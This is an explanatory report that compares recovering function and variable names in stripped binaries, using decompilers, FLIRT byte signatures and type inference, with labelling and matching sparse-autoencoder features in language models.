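# Naming functions and variables in stripped binaries and labelling features in neural networks

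## What compilation removes and what a trained network never had

Software reverse engineering is the study of a program without its source code, the text that its programmers wrote. Security analysts use it on malware and commercial products, and maintainers use it on old software whose source code has been lost. They work from a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs, which seldom contains the names the programmers gave to functions and variables. *Variable Name Recovery in Decompiled Binary Code using Constrained Masked Language Modeling* (Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual first step as working out what the code does and renaming its variables one at a time. The main tool for this is the decompiler, which turns machine code back into C-like text. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) begins its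 history with Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac decompiler of the 1960s.

Interpretability research is a younger field with a similar task. Researchers study a trained neural network, usually a language model, and try to work out what its internal parts respond to or do. When they think they know, they give the part a short description, such as "names of months". Both fields therefore add labels where there are none and then have to check whether the labels are right, but they start from different material.

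### One function, three ways

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Here is a small invented function in the language C, which copies a key into a record describing a login session:

```c
struct session {
    int  id;
    int  key_len;
    char key[32];
};

int set_key(struct session *s, const char *text)
{
    int n = strlen(text);
    if (n > 32)
        return -1;
    s->key_len = n;
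    memcpy(s->key, text, n);
    return 0;
}
```

In C's standard library, `strlen` counts the characters in a string and `memcpy` copies bytes. The record (a `struct`) has three fields. On an ordinary PC an integer takes four bytes, so `id` is at the start of the record, `key_len` at offset 4 and `key` at offset 8.

The middle of the compiled function looks roughly like this on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, though the details vary by compiler. Explanations follow the semicolons.

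```
call    strlen
cmp     eax, 32        ; compare the length with 32
jg      loc_401230     ; if greater, go to the failure exit
mov     [rbx+4], eax   ; store the length at offset 4
movsxd  rdx, eax       ; how many bytes to copy
lea     rdi, [rbx+8]   ; where to copy them: offset 8
mov     rsi, rbp       ; where to copy them from
call    memcpy
```

`eax`, `rbx` and the rest are registers, the processor's own small storage slots. A decompiler would turn the whole function into something like this:

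```c
int sub_401200(__int64 a1, const char *a2)
{
  int v3;

  v3 = strlen(a2);
  if ( v3 > 32 )
    return -1;
  *(_DWORD *)(a1 + 4) = v3;
  memcpy((void *)(a1 + 8), a2, v3);
  return 0;
}
```

The expression with `_DWORD` means "the four bytes at offset 4 from `a1`". The logic is still there, and a patient reader can follow it. But the names `session`, `set_key`, `key_len` and `key` are gone, and with them any sign that the code deals with keys or logins. The code also no longer shows that the data is a record. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known vulnerabilities in compiled programs, lists the conversion of structure fields into constant memory offsets among the effects of compilation.

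In *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) describe a structure for a point, with fields `x` and `y`, which the decompiler renders as a two-element array, `v1[0]` and `v1[1]`. An analyst might guess that `v1` is a point, but they note that it would still be unclear which element is which coordinate, or whether the coordinates are Cartesian.

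Hex-Rays, which makes the disassembler IDA and a widely used decompiler, explains IDA's placeholder names in *Igor's tip of the week #34*. The prefix gives the kind of item (`sub_` for the start of a function, `loc_` for another instruction, `dword_` for a 32-bit piece of data), and the suffix is normally its address. IDA doesn't store these names but generates them each time it prints the listing. Ghidra, another decompiler, uses similar placeholders, such as `FUN_0013a1f0` and `param_1`.

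### What stripping deletes and what survives

A program loses its names in two steps. Compilation drops comments, local variable names and the programmer's own types, since the machine instructions don't use them. Function names survive this step because the compiler's output normally includes a symbol table, which lists functions and global variables with their addresses.

A programmer can also ask the compiler for debug information, an optional record that links the machine code to source lines, variable names and data structures. The usual format on Linux is DWARF. *DWARF Debugging Format* (Eager, 2012), written by the chair of the committee responsible for the format, describes the record as a set of entries. Each entry has a tag for the kind of thing it describes (a subroutine, a variable, an argument) and a list of attributes such as name, type and location. For the function above,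 the record would contain an entry for `set_key`, with its start and end addresses, and one each for `s`, `text` and `n`. Microsoft's compiler puts the equivalent record in a separate file.

Stripping deletes the symbol table and the debug information without changing how the program runs. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard practice for production software, partly because it makes the file smaller and partly because it makes reverse engineering harder. The paper shows the same code before and after stripping. With function names like `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`, a reader can quickly guess that the code is the part of a database that detects when two operations are each waiting for the other. After stripping, the names are `sub_FFB80` and `sub_100390`. The standard Linux tool, documented in *strip(1)*, also has an option that keeps only the debug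 information, so a company can store it separately and ship the program without it. Researchers can later use this information as an imperfect answer key.

Quite a lot survives. Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026), in *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY*, built a collection of 73,610 binaries from 248 open-source projects, and for the AI agents that they set to search it they drew up a list of what stripping leaves behind:

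| What the analyst might use | Survives stripping? | Stable from one build to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of imported library functions | Yes | Highly |
| Text strings | Yes | Highly |
| Which function calls which | Yes | Moderately |
| Branches and loops within a function | Yes | Moderately |
| Names of the program's own functions | No | – |
| Addresses | Yes | No, they change with every build |

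Imported names survive because the operating system uses them to connect the program to its libraries when it starts, so `strlen` and `memcpy` are still legible in `sub_401200`. If the compiler had copied the library's code into the program instead, those names would have been lost too. Constants survive because they are part of the instructions, so the 32 and the offsets 4 and 8 are still there.

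Liu and colleagues measured indirectly how much these losses matter in practice. They gave language models five functions, a description of a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, and asked which function had the flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 picked correctly 88% of the time from source code and 78% from decompiled code; the much smaller Gemma 4 fell from 79% to 52%. These drops shouldn't be attributed entirely to lost names, because decompiled code also has worse types and stranger structure, and a patch usually mentions the function's source name, which may help only when the model is given source code.

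A binary doesn't contain enough information to determine its original source. Lacomis, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *DIRE*, show that a `for` loop counting with `i` and a `while` loop counting with `n` can compile to identical instructions. The same source can also decompile to different code depending on how it was built. Liu and colleagues decompiled different builds of the same vulnerable functions and compared the results using CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. Two builds by the same compiler scored between 0.53 and 0.69 on average, while a Linux build and a Windows build scored only about 0.3. Chen and colleagues call variable names "technically impossible to recover". Strictly, that is right, since nothing in the bytes distinguishes `n` from `len`, but an analyst can still guess well and sometimes guess the exact name.

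### Neurons, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists using weights, which are numbers set by training. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and it outputs a single number for each token, called its activation. The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model and see where its activation is high.

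This works less well than one would hope, because many neurons are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several unrelated things. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations in other terms. If x is the list of activations for one token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction, itself a list of numbers as long as x. The SAE learns the directions once, for all text. The coefficients f it computes anew for each token, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. A feature is one of these directions, and its coefficient is the feature's activation on that token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 262,000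 features, of which a few dozen are typically active on any one token.

What a researcher sees of a feature is mostly a list of texts with numbers. This one comes from the instructions that Paulo and colleagues wrote for the language model that does their labelling, so it is a worked example and tidier than most real features:

| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
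| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| really there's more **than meets the eye** | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

Its label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." A real feature from the same paper is active on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", among others, and has a long label about words for movement or change, often in the sense of going back.

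A feature also has an identifier of sorts. Paulo and colleagues, for example, mention feature 157 of the 131,000-feature dictionary for layer 32 of Google's model Gemma 2 9b. Like `sub_401200`, this identifier records a position. But the function now labelled `sub_401200` was once called `set_key`, a name that a person typed and that probably still exists in a repository somewhere. Compilers do create temporary variables of their own and sometimes merge the code of several source functions into one, but a stripped variable usually had a name that someone chose. No one ever named feature 157. One training process set the model's weights and another found the feature's direction.

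A network also has no fully settled list of things to label. A binary contains a definite set of instructions whatever the analyst does, but the features of a layer depend on the dictionary that researchers train, and a dictionary of 16,000 directions gives a different list from one of 131,000. The evidence for labelling features also depends on the choice of text. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through Gemma in short passages, about 15% of the features in the larger dictionary were never active, so there were no texts to label them from. With text closer to what the SAE had been trained on, that fell to 1%.

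### Identity, behaviour and purpose

People can use names and labels to make different kinds of claims, and much confusion comes from checking one kind with evidence for another. The three-way split below is original to this report, not taken from either field's literature.

A claim of **identity**, such as "this is the library's `strlen`", is that something is the same as a known thing. An analyst needs a reference copy to settle it. If the unknown function's bytes match those of `strlen` in a particular library release, and match nothing else, there is little doubt that the claim is true, even if the analyst hasn't understood the code.

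A claim of **behaviour** is about what something does or how the program uses it, such as "`a1` is a pointer to a record with an integer at offset 4". The evidence is in the program itself. `sub_401200` compares a four-byte number with 32 as a signed integer, then stores that number at `a1 + 4`, and anyone can check this by reading the instructions or running them.

It is easy to confuse what a function does with where its code came from. In its tips for analysts, Hex-Rays takes an ARM function of five instructions and repairs the types in its decompiled form. In the following week's instalment, Hex-Rays describes the function as copying bytes from one place to another and stopping at the first zero byte, then concludes that it is a trivial implementation of `strcpy`, the standard routine for copying a string. That conclusion is well supported as a description of behaviour, but it does not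 establish that the code came from any particular library, because a programmer could have written the same loop by hand. An analyst who wants to know which library version a program contains, for example to look for a known flaw, would need evidence of the code's origin.

A claim of **purpose** is about what something is for, such as "this holds the session key". The function alone is not enough to support it, because the compiler would produce the same instructions if `key` were changed to `username` throughout the source. To defend "session key", an analyst has to look outside the function, at where the copied bytes go next, perhaps into an encryption routine, or at an error message near one of the callers.

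Sometimes a function's own code contains clues to its purpose. In Hex-Rays' *Introduction to Decompilation vs. Disassembly*, the function `sub_4061C0` writes "smtp." into a buffer, searches its other argument for character 64 (the @ sign), and appends whatever follows it. SMTP is the protocol for sending email, so the function very likely guesses the name of a mail server from someone's email address. A reader can't tell from these lines whether it does so to help a user set up a mail program or to help a worm send spam.

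Feature labels express the same kinds of claim, but less evenly. There is hardly anything to check a claim of identity against, because nobody has a reference collection of features whose meaning is already known. Most labels are claims about behaviour. The evidence for the label "idioms", for example, is that the feature is active on idioms and inactive elsewhere. Behaviour also includes a feature's effect on the model's output. Feature 157, mentioned above, has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, but Paulo and colleagues found that activating it makes the model produce words related to reputation. To show this, they had to intervene by changing the feature's value while the model ran.

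Purpose is harder to define for a feature than for a variable. A variable's purpose is what the programmer intended, even if nobody can now ask them. Since no programmer wrote the feature, its purpose, if the term applies at all, is presumably its role in the rest of the network's computation. Texts that activate the feature are only indirect evidence of that role; a researcher would have to trace what later layers do with the feature.

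## Recognising known library functions by their bytes

An analyst can usually get the library itself, which provides the reference copy needed to identify its functions in a stripped binary. A tool can store the bytes of each library function with its name, as a signature, and search the binary for those bytes.

IDA recognises library functions with FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology), which first appeared in 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. FLIRT can save a lot of work. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, which describes the original algorithm, counts 58 library functions and one function written by the programmer in a "Hello, world!" program built with one compiler. Hex-Rays found that about half of the functions in real programs came from libraries.

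### From 32 bytes to a name

Simply comparing whole functions doesn't work, because some bytes change from program to program. When a compiler translates a call to another function, it doesn't yet know that function's address, so it leaves zeros. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, fills in most of these gaps, and the operating system fills in the rest when the program starts. A FLIRT pattern therefore consists of the first 32 bytes of a function with these variable bytes masked. In the four patterns below, two characters stand for one byte and dots are the mask:

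```
558BEC0EFF7604..........59595DC3558BEC0EFF7604..........59595DC3  _registerbgidriver
558BEC1E078A66048A460E8B5E108B4E0AD1E9D1E980E1C0024E0C8A6E0A8A76  _biosdisk
558BEC1EB41AC55604CD211F5DC3....................................  _setdta
558BEC1EB42FCD210653B41A8B5606CD21B44E8B4E088B5604CD219C5993B41A  _findfirst
```

All four start with `55 8B EC`, the instructions that functions of that era typically used to set up their stack space. FLIRT stores such shared beginnings once, in a tree. The root here holds `55 8B EC`. One branch continues with `0E` and leads to `_registerbgidriver`. The other continues with `1E` and splits again, into `07` for `_biosdisk` and `B4` for the remaining two. IDA walks down the tree at every position where a function might start, instead of trying each pattern in turn, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions.

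Large libraries contain many functions with the same first 32 bytes. For these, FLIRT uses a CRC16, a 16-bit checksum, of the bytes from the 33rd up to the next variable byte. That stretch is 20 bytes long for `_chmod` and 18 for `_access`, and their checksums differ, so FLIRT can tell the two functions apart.

The checksum can't distinguish `_tolower` from `_toupper`, which change the case of a letter, because it covers only the three bytes before the next variable byte, and those are the same in both functions. FLIRT then looks for a single later position where the candidates differ. Here it is 12 bytes past the end of the checksummed stretch, where one function has `00` and the other has `FF`.

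`_strupr` and `_strlwr`, which do the same job for a whole string, have identical fixed bytes and differ only in that one calls `_toupper` and the other `_tolower`. The address in a call is variable, so IDA has to tell them apart by the name of the called function. The signature records that the reference at offset 11 (in hexadecimal) should lead to `_toupper` in one case and `_tolower` in the other, so the name `_strupr` can depend on one byte in a different function. If IDA hasn't yet named the called function, it puts the decision off to a second pass.

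The last case in the documentation, `_remove` and `_unlink`, has no solution because the two functions have identical fixed bytes and refer to the same names. Hex-Rays calls this a collision and reports that it is frequent in standard libraries, especially those for C++. An analyst can still tell from the code that the function deletes a file, since both versions pass MS-DOS the request number for that operation, but nothing in the function itself shows which of the two names the programmer called it by.

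### No name rather than a wrong one

The person who builds a signature file decides by hand which of the colliding functions to include. Hex-Rays designed FLIRT on the principle that a wrong name is worse than a missing one. Analysts eventually read a function that still has its placeholder name, but they probably skip one labelled as a well-known library routine. In malware, one wrong name could therefore hide the code the analyst is looking for.

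The functions left unnamed because of this caution are mostly short. FLIRT ignores any function under four bytes that refers to no outside name. Somewhat longer functions can be just as risky. The documentation gives the example of a five-instruction function that only returns zero, and warns that recognising it would produce many misidentifications because many unrelated functions compile to the same code. Skipping a short function can also leave another unnamed. For example, without a name for `_tolower`, FLIRT may not be able to name `_strlwr`.

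Hex-Rays also reduced the risk of accidental matches by keeping a separate signature file for each compiler. IDA compares the program's start-up code with a separate set of signatures to identify the compiler, then loads that compiler's file. On the "Hello, world!" program, the original version named every function except one, which was a single jump instruction, and made no mistakes. This was an easy test, though, because nearly all of the program was library code from a compiler that Hex-Rays already had signatures for.

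### What FLIRT 2.0 adds

With `_strupr`, the name of the called function identifies the caller. FLIRT 2.0, which Hex-Rays introduced in IDA 9.5, can also use an identified caller to name what it references. According to Hex-Rays' *Overview* of the technology, the new signature format (version 11) records the references that each library function makes. Once a function has matched, IDA can follow its references and name the code and data they lead to. This names helper functions without their own signatures, and the library's global variables, tables and strings, which the original algorithm did not name.

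IDA bases each name it assigns this way on an earlier match, so one wrong match can now lead to more wrong names. The references could in principle also settle some collisions. If a known library function calls `_unlink` and not `_remove`, a match on the caller would identify the function it calls as `_unlink`. Hex-Rays doesn't say whether FLIRT 2.0 does this.

The bundled signatures for current Microsoft C runtimes and the new ones for glibc, the usual C library on Linux, have the extra references. Older signature files work as before, but converting them to the new format doesn't add the references, so someone has to rebuild the signatures from the library. Hex-Rays promises more named functions in stripped programs that contain their own copies of libraries, but gives no match rate.

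*How to Create F.L.I.R.T Signature Using Yara Rules for Static Analysis* (2023), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, reports a test of the older version on 50 samples of Linux malware. On average, JPCERT/CC's signatures covered about 60% of the functions in samples for x86 processors and about 30% in samples for ARM. In a few of the x86 samples, they covered more than 90%. These percentages seem to refer to all functions, including those written for the malware itself, which no library signature could name, so the signatures probably recognised a higher share of the library functions.

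### Where byte matching fails

A signature describes one compiled form of a function, but the same source code can compile to many. *Plugin focus*, Unterbrink's guest post on the Hex-Rays blog, gives the example of the encryption library OpenSSL, where a function's bytes depend on the compiler and its version, the library's version and the compiler settings. Compilers often leave out the opening bytes `55 8B EC` when they optimise, and then a pattern that starts with them can't match. Inlining is worse because the compiler copies the body of a small function into its callers, which may leave no separate function to recognise. The linker can also change the code, and Hex-Rays shows one replacing a long-distance call with three shorter instructions that have the same effect.

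In *Labeling Library Functions in Stripped Binaries*, Jacobson, Rosenblum and Miller described the existing methods as brittle for reasons like these. The practical response has been to make more signatures. Hex-Rays added thousands with IDA 9.0. Since version 9.1, IDA can detect which version of the Rust language a program uses and build signatures for that version, according to Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.1*.

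Unterbrink writes about Nim, a programming language that some malware authors have adopted, and shows that small differences in compiled code can make a match fail. He compiled Nim's standard library, made a signature file from it, and then compiled a four-line program that prints "Hello World!" using the same compiler settings. The print function, `echoBinSafe`, was in the signature file, yet IDA didn't recognise it in the program. Although the source and compiler were the same, Nim had built the function slightly differently for the library, so the bytes didn't match. The library version set up the stack differently and included extra calls, such as one to the Windows function `EnterCriticalSection`.

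He stopped using the library file and wrote a script that reads the source of Nim's standard libraries and generates a meaningless program that calls their functions. Compiling this program produces the functions in the form they take in ordinary Nim programs. He made the signatures from the compiled program, because the reference copy has to come from the same kind of build as the target.

### Matching features between dictionaries

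A feature's direction, stored with its label, is the obvious counterpart of a byte signature. A researcher who trained a new SAE could look for the same direction in the new dictionary and copy the label over. The easiest way to test this is to train two SAEs on the same text and the same layer of the same network, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to pair them up. Each feature has two directions: the decoder direction, which is the d in the formula given earlier, and an encoder direction, which the SAE uses to calculate the feature's activation. The usual measure of how close two directions u and v are is their cosine similarity,

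cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two sets, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. That corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which may sound generous, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

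Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the unmatched features were not obviously junk. One had a label about definite articles and other words common in legal language, and the label scored 0.91 out of 1 when a language model used it to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, at a similarity of 0.27, had a label about punctuation and short connecting words. A pair at 0.75 had nearly the same label in both dictionaries, about percentage signs. The Hungarian algorithm assigns every feature a partner even when the match is poor, so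 the threshold serves the same purpose as FLIRT's practice of leaving a function unnamed rather than guessing. Without the threshold, the punctuation feature would have received the label about legal language.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied individual features on a larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they compared only decoder directions and used a different model and smaller dictionaries. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more text shrank this last group until it levelled off at around 8%.

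The type of SAE also matters. The SAE in the main experiment kept only the 64 strongest features for each token. An older type, which penalises activity without setting a fixed limit, had 81% of its features in the stable group and almost none in the unstable one. But it reproduced the network's activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the main SAE. A researcher could therefore get more reliable matches by accepting a less accurate description of the network.

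Gerasimov and colleagues offer one explanation for why some features don't reappear from one run to the next. They found that the unstable directions differ between runs but together fill much the same region of the space each time. Similarly, if north, south, east and west have no special status on a flat map, any two crossing axes will locate a point, and different people may draw different ones. To test the idea, they built artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of these to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, while the confined 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real network has this cause. Where it does apply, a signature could describe only the plane, because there is no fixed individual feature within it.

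They also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The resulting features could still get high-scoring labels, but hardly any recurred across seeds. Recurrence is therefore useful evidence that a feature comes from what the network has learned, which a good label score alone can't provide.

The amount of training text also affects how well features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 67% of the features got the same partner from both pairings, but only 2% also reached the 0.7 similarity threshold. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. Partners below the threshold can have very different labels. In another type of SAE, a feature labelled as medical vocabulary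 was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code, at a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues give, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be a strange coincidence unless the two runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about earlier work on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The Gemma Scope team told them that every SAE had started from the same seed, which may partly explain the matches between layers.

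### Matching features between models

Feature directions from two different networks can't be compared directly, because the networks' activations are lists of numbers with unrelated meanings and often different lengths. One solution is to compare how the features behave on the same text. *Towards Universality* (2024) ran a million tokens through Pythia and through Mamba, a model with a different architecture, and looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with those of each Pythia feature. Another solution is to learn a translation from one model's activations to the other's and apply it to the features, as in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). These methods find real overlap, but not a common list of features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that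 some groups of features have similar relations to one another in different models, but many groups do not.

More recent work trains one dictionary for several models, so that features don't have to be matched afterwards. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), an adapter converts each model's activations into a shared form, and a single SAE with 32,768 features describes the result, using 32 features at a time. When two models read the same text, they shared roughly 24 of the 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (features active in both divided by features active in either). The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE.

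This looks more like a signature file than anything else in the field, since a label attached to feature 19,604 (cardinal numbers) applies to all the models. But the method itself produces some of the agreement between models, because the adapters are designed to make their activations comparable. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out a similar bias in a related method, where training one dictionary to reconstruct two models favours features that both share over features that only one has.

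A label can also carry over when the feature's role does not. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a common dictionary too, found that labels checked on one model mostly held for the others, but warns that this doesn't make the features functionally equivalent. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem within single models. It searched Gemma 2 for features involved in translation in four settings and found 22 that appeared in all four. When the researchers intervened on these features, only one had a robust effect across languages. The same search in Gemma 3 also found 22 recurring features, and again only one passed the intervention test. A match on activations supports a claim about when a feature is active, but even a very consistent match may tell us little about what the feature does.

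### What a network signature would have to hold fixed

If two researchers use the same network and the same published SAE, feature 157 in one copy is feature 157 in the other, and its label carries over exactly. Matching features becomes a problem when someone retrains either the SAE or the network. The table compares what a signature would then need with what FLIRT relies on.

| | Library function | SAE feature |
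|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | Bytes | Encoder and decoder directions |
| What has to stay the same | Compiler and version, library version, settings | Network weights and layer, scaling of activations, SAE type and size, sparsity setting, source and amount of training text |
| What the pattern should ignore | Addresses | The feature's index number |
| What counts as a match | Equal bytes | Similarity above a chosen threshold |
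| Where the name comes from | The library's programmers | Usually a language model |

Keeping everything in the second row the same is usually enough for a compiler, because the same source and settings give the same code, but it isn't enough for an SAE. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries will converge on the same features, apart from their order, if four conditions hold: the two runs have the same objective and set-up, they see enough text for their samples to represent the same underlying data, training gets close to the best possible solution, and that solution is unique. A researcher can meet the first condition by choosing the same set-up and the second by using enough text. The third is doubtful, since Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many separate solutions in which training can get stuck. The fourth depends on the network's activations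 and may be false for features that share a plane.

Fixing the random seed as well would make more features match, but the agreement would come partly from the shared starting point, so a researcher could no longer use it as evidence about the network. A sounder signature file would include only features that had reappeared under many different seeds, and would leave the rest unlabelled. Even then, a match would show only that the new feature is the same as the old one. If the language model had mislabelled the old feature, the new feature would get the same wrong label.

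## Inferring a variable's type from how the program uses it

A signature can't identify `set_key`, because no library contains it. For a program's own functions, an analyst has only the instructions, and a tool can recover types from them more reliably than anything else. A type describes the kind of value a variable holds, such as a signed integer or a pointer to a record with certain fields. Even without the declared types, the compiled program still has to use a pointer as a pointer. Type-inference tools collect evidence from every instruction about how values are used and work out which types would fit all of it.

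### From instructions to constraints

The tool first gives each register and memory slot an unknown type, with a fresh unknown whenever the program puts a new value there. It then writes down what each instruction implies about the unknowns:

| What the program does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Loads four bytes from address `p` | `p` is a readable pointer with a four-byte field at offset 0 |
| Stores four bytes at `p+4` | `p` is a writable pointer with a four-byte field at offset 4 |
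| Compares `x` and `y` as signed numbers | Both are signed integers |
| Passes `x` to `close()` | `x` is a file descriptor, the small integer that stands for an open file on Unix systems |

On a 32-bit processor, the same instruction adds two numbers or moves a pointer along by some number of bytes, so an addition doesn't establish that both operands are numbers. *TIE* (Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley) therefore records three alternatives for each 32-bit addition (number plus number, pointer plus number, number plus pointer) and uses other constraints to choose between them. For example, if the program later reads memory at the resulting address, one of the operands must have been a pointer.

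These rules recover a good part of `struct session` from `sub_401200`. The call to `strlen` shows that `a2` points to text, and the signed comparison shows that the length is a signed integer. The store and copy that follow show that `a1` points to a record with an integer at offset 4 and a run of bytes from offset 8. The rules don't recover the field `id`, because this function never accesses it. Some of these inferences depend on knowing the parameter types of `strlen` and `memcpy`, so recognising library functions also helps a tool infer types in the code that calls them.

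This method has no close equivalent for neural network features. A processor has different instructions for different kinds of value, but a network puts every activation through much the same multiplications and additions, so a researcher can infer little about what a feature represents from the operations alone. The researcher can still look at how the feature changes the model's output, which a later section covers.

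### Equal types or subtypes

When a program copies a value, the simplest approach is to give the source and destination the same type, which researchers call unification. *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers* (Soni, Dutcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ghidra does this. Hex-Rays doesn't publish its method.

Unification can go wrong on ordinary code. Suppose a program calls `f(0, NULL)`, where the first parameter is an integer and the second a pointer. Both arguments are zero, so the compiler clears one register and passes it twice:

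```
xor   eax, eax    ; set eax to zero
push  eax
push  eax
call  f
```

Unification sets the type of `eax` equal to the types of both parameters, and an integer and a pointer become the same thing.

A mistake elsewhere in the analysis can do more damage. Noonan, Loginov and Cok (2016), in *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code*, describe functions that start with `push ecx` only to reserve four bytes of stack space. An analysis may wrongly conclude that `ecx` holds a parameter. Suppose that two callers happen to have unrelated values in `ecx` at that moment, one a file descriptor `fd` and the other a pointer `msg` to some text:

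| | Unification | Subtyping |
|---|---|---|
| First caller | type of `fd` = type of the false parameter | `fd` ⊑ false parameter |
| Second caller | type of `msg` = type of the false parameter | `msg` ⊑ false parameter |
| Result | `fd` and `msg` have the same type | No constraint makes `fd` and `msg` equal |

Unification also spreads the error to every variable that shares a type with `fd` or `msg`, possibly in distant parts of the program. Noonan and colleagues encountered this problem in their early experiments, and their workarounds grew until they made up a disproportionate part of the analysis.

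Retypd instead uses subtyping, in which a copy constrains the types in only one direction. A ⊑ B means that A is a subtype of B, so the program can use an A wherever it expects a B. Copying `y` into `x` gives Y ⊑ X but not the reverse. Retypd combines these constraints with an analysis of which assignments can reach each use.

Pointers need an extra rule, because a program can both read and write through them. Consider three statements: `p = q`, then `*p = x`, then `y = *q`. The value of `x` ends up in `y`, so a tool should be able to derive X ⊑ Y. Retypd gives every pointer separate load and store types. The copy gives Q ⊑ P, the write gives X ⊑ P.store, and the read gives Q.load ⊑ Y. Store types run in the opposite direction to the copy, so P.store ⊑ Q.store. Finally, a program can read back whatever it writes through a pointer, so Q.store ⊑ Q.load. Together these make a chain:

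X ⊑ P.store ⊑ Q.store ⊑ Q.load ⊑ Y

If a pointer had only one target type, Retypd would have to make the target types of `p` and `q` equal to get the same result, which would bring back unification for every value that passes through a pointer.

TIE introduced subtyping for machine code, with an upper and a lower bound on each type, but it couldn't express types that refer to themselves, such as those of linked lists. *BinSub* (Smith, 2024) rebuilt Retypd's type system on a simpler mathematical basis. It was similarly precise and ran 63 times faster on average on 1,568 functions.

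### A linked list recovered from machine code

Noonan and colleagues demonstrate Retypd on a function that walks to the end of a linked list and closes the file recorded there:

```c
struct LL {
    struct LL *next;               /* offset 0 */
    int handle;                    /* offset 4 */
};

int close_last(struct LL *list)
{
    while (list->next != NULL)     /* find the last element */
        list = list->next;
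    return close(list->handle);    /* close its file */
}
```

The listing below shows the main part of the compiled 32-bit code, with slightly simplified constraints. IN is the type of the function's argument, D is the type of `edx` when the program reaches `check`, A and H are the types of the two values loaded into `eax`, and S is the type of the value the program passes to `close`.

```
        mov   edx, [ebp+arg_0]   ; IN ⊑ D
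        jmp   check
next:   mov   edx, eax           ; A ⊑ D
check:  mov   eax, [edx]         ; D.load@0 ⊑ A
        test  eax, eax           ; is it zero?
        jnz   next               ; if not, go round again
        mov   eax, [edx+4]       ; D.load@4 ⊑ H
        mov   [ebp+arg_0], eax   ; H ⊑ S
        leave
        jmp   close              ; S ⊑ int, S ⊑ #FileDescriptor
```

The notation D.load@4 means "what the program gets by reading four bytes at offset 4 from D". Two of the constraints, D.load@0 ⊑ A and A ⊑ D, form a loop, so D.load@0 ⊑ D. The first field of the record is therefore another pointer of the same kind, which makes this a linked list. The second field is both an integer and a file descriptor, because D.load@4 ⊑ H ⊑ S and S has to be both. Near the end, the program overwrites the list pointer in `arg_0` with the descriptor, and Retypd gives the new value its own type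 (a later section covers shared storage).

Retypd simplifies the constraints and converts the result to C:

```c
typedef struct {
    Struct_0 *field_0;
    int field_4;                    // #FileDescriptor
} Struct_0;

int close_last(const Struct_0 *);   // result: #SuccessZ
```

The inferred record has the correct structure. Retypd also added `const`, meaning the function doesn't modify the record, because Retypd found loads through the pointer but no stores. In its tests, it recovered 98% of the `const` marks on parameters in the original source. Soni and colleagues reply that this is a poor measure of a tool's overall ability, since the distinction rarely matters to an analyst.

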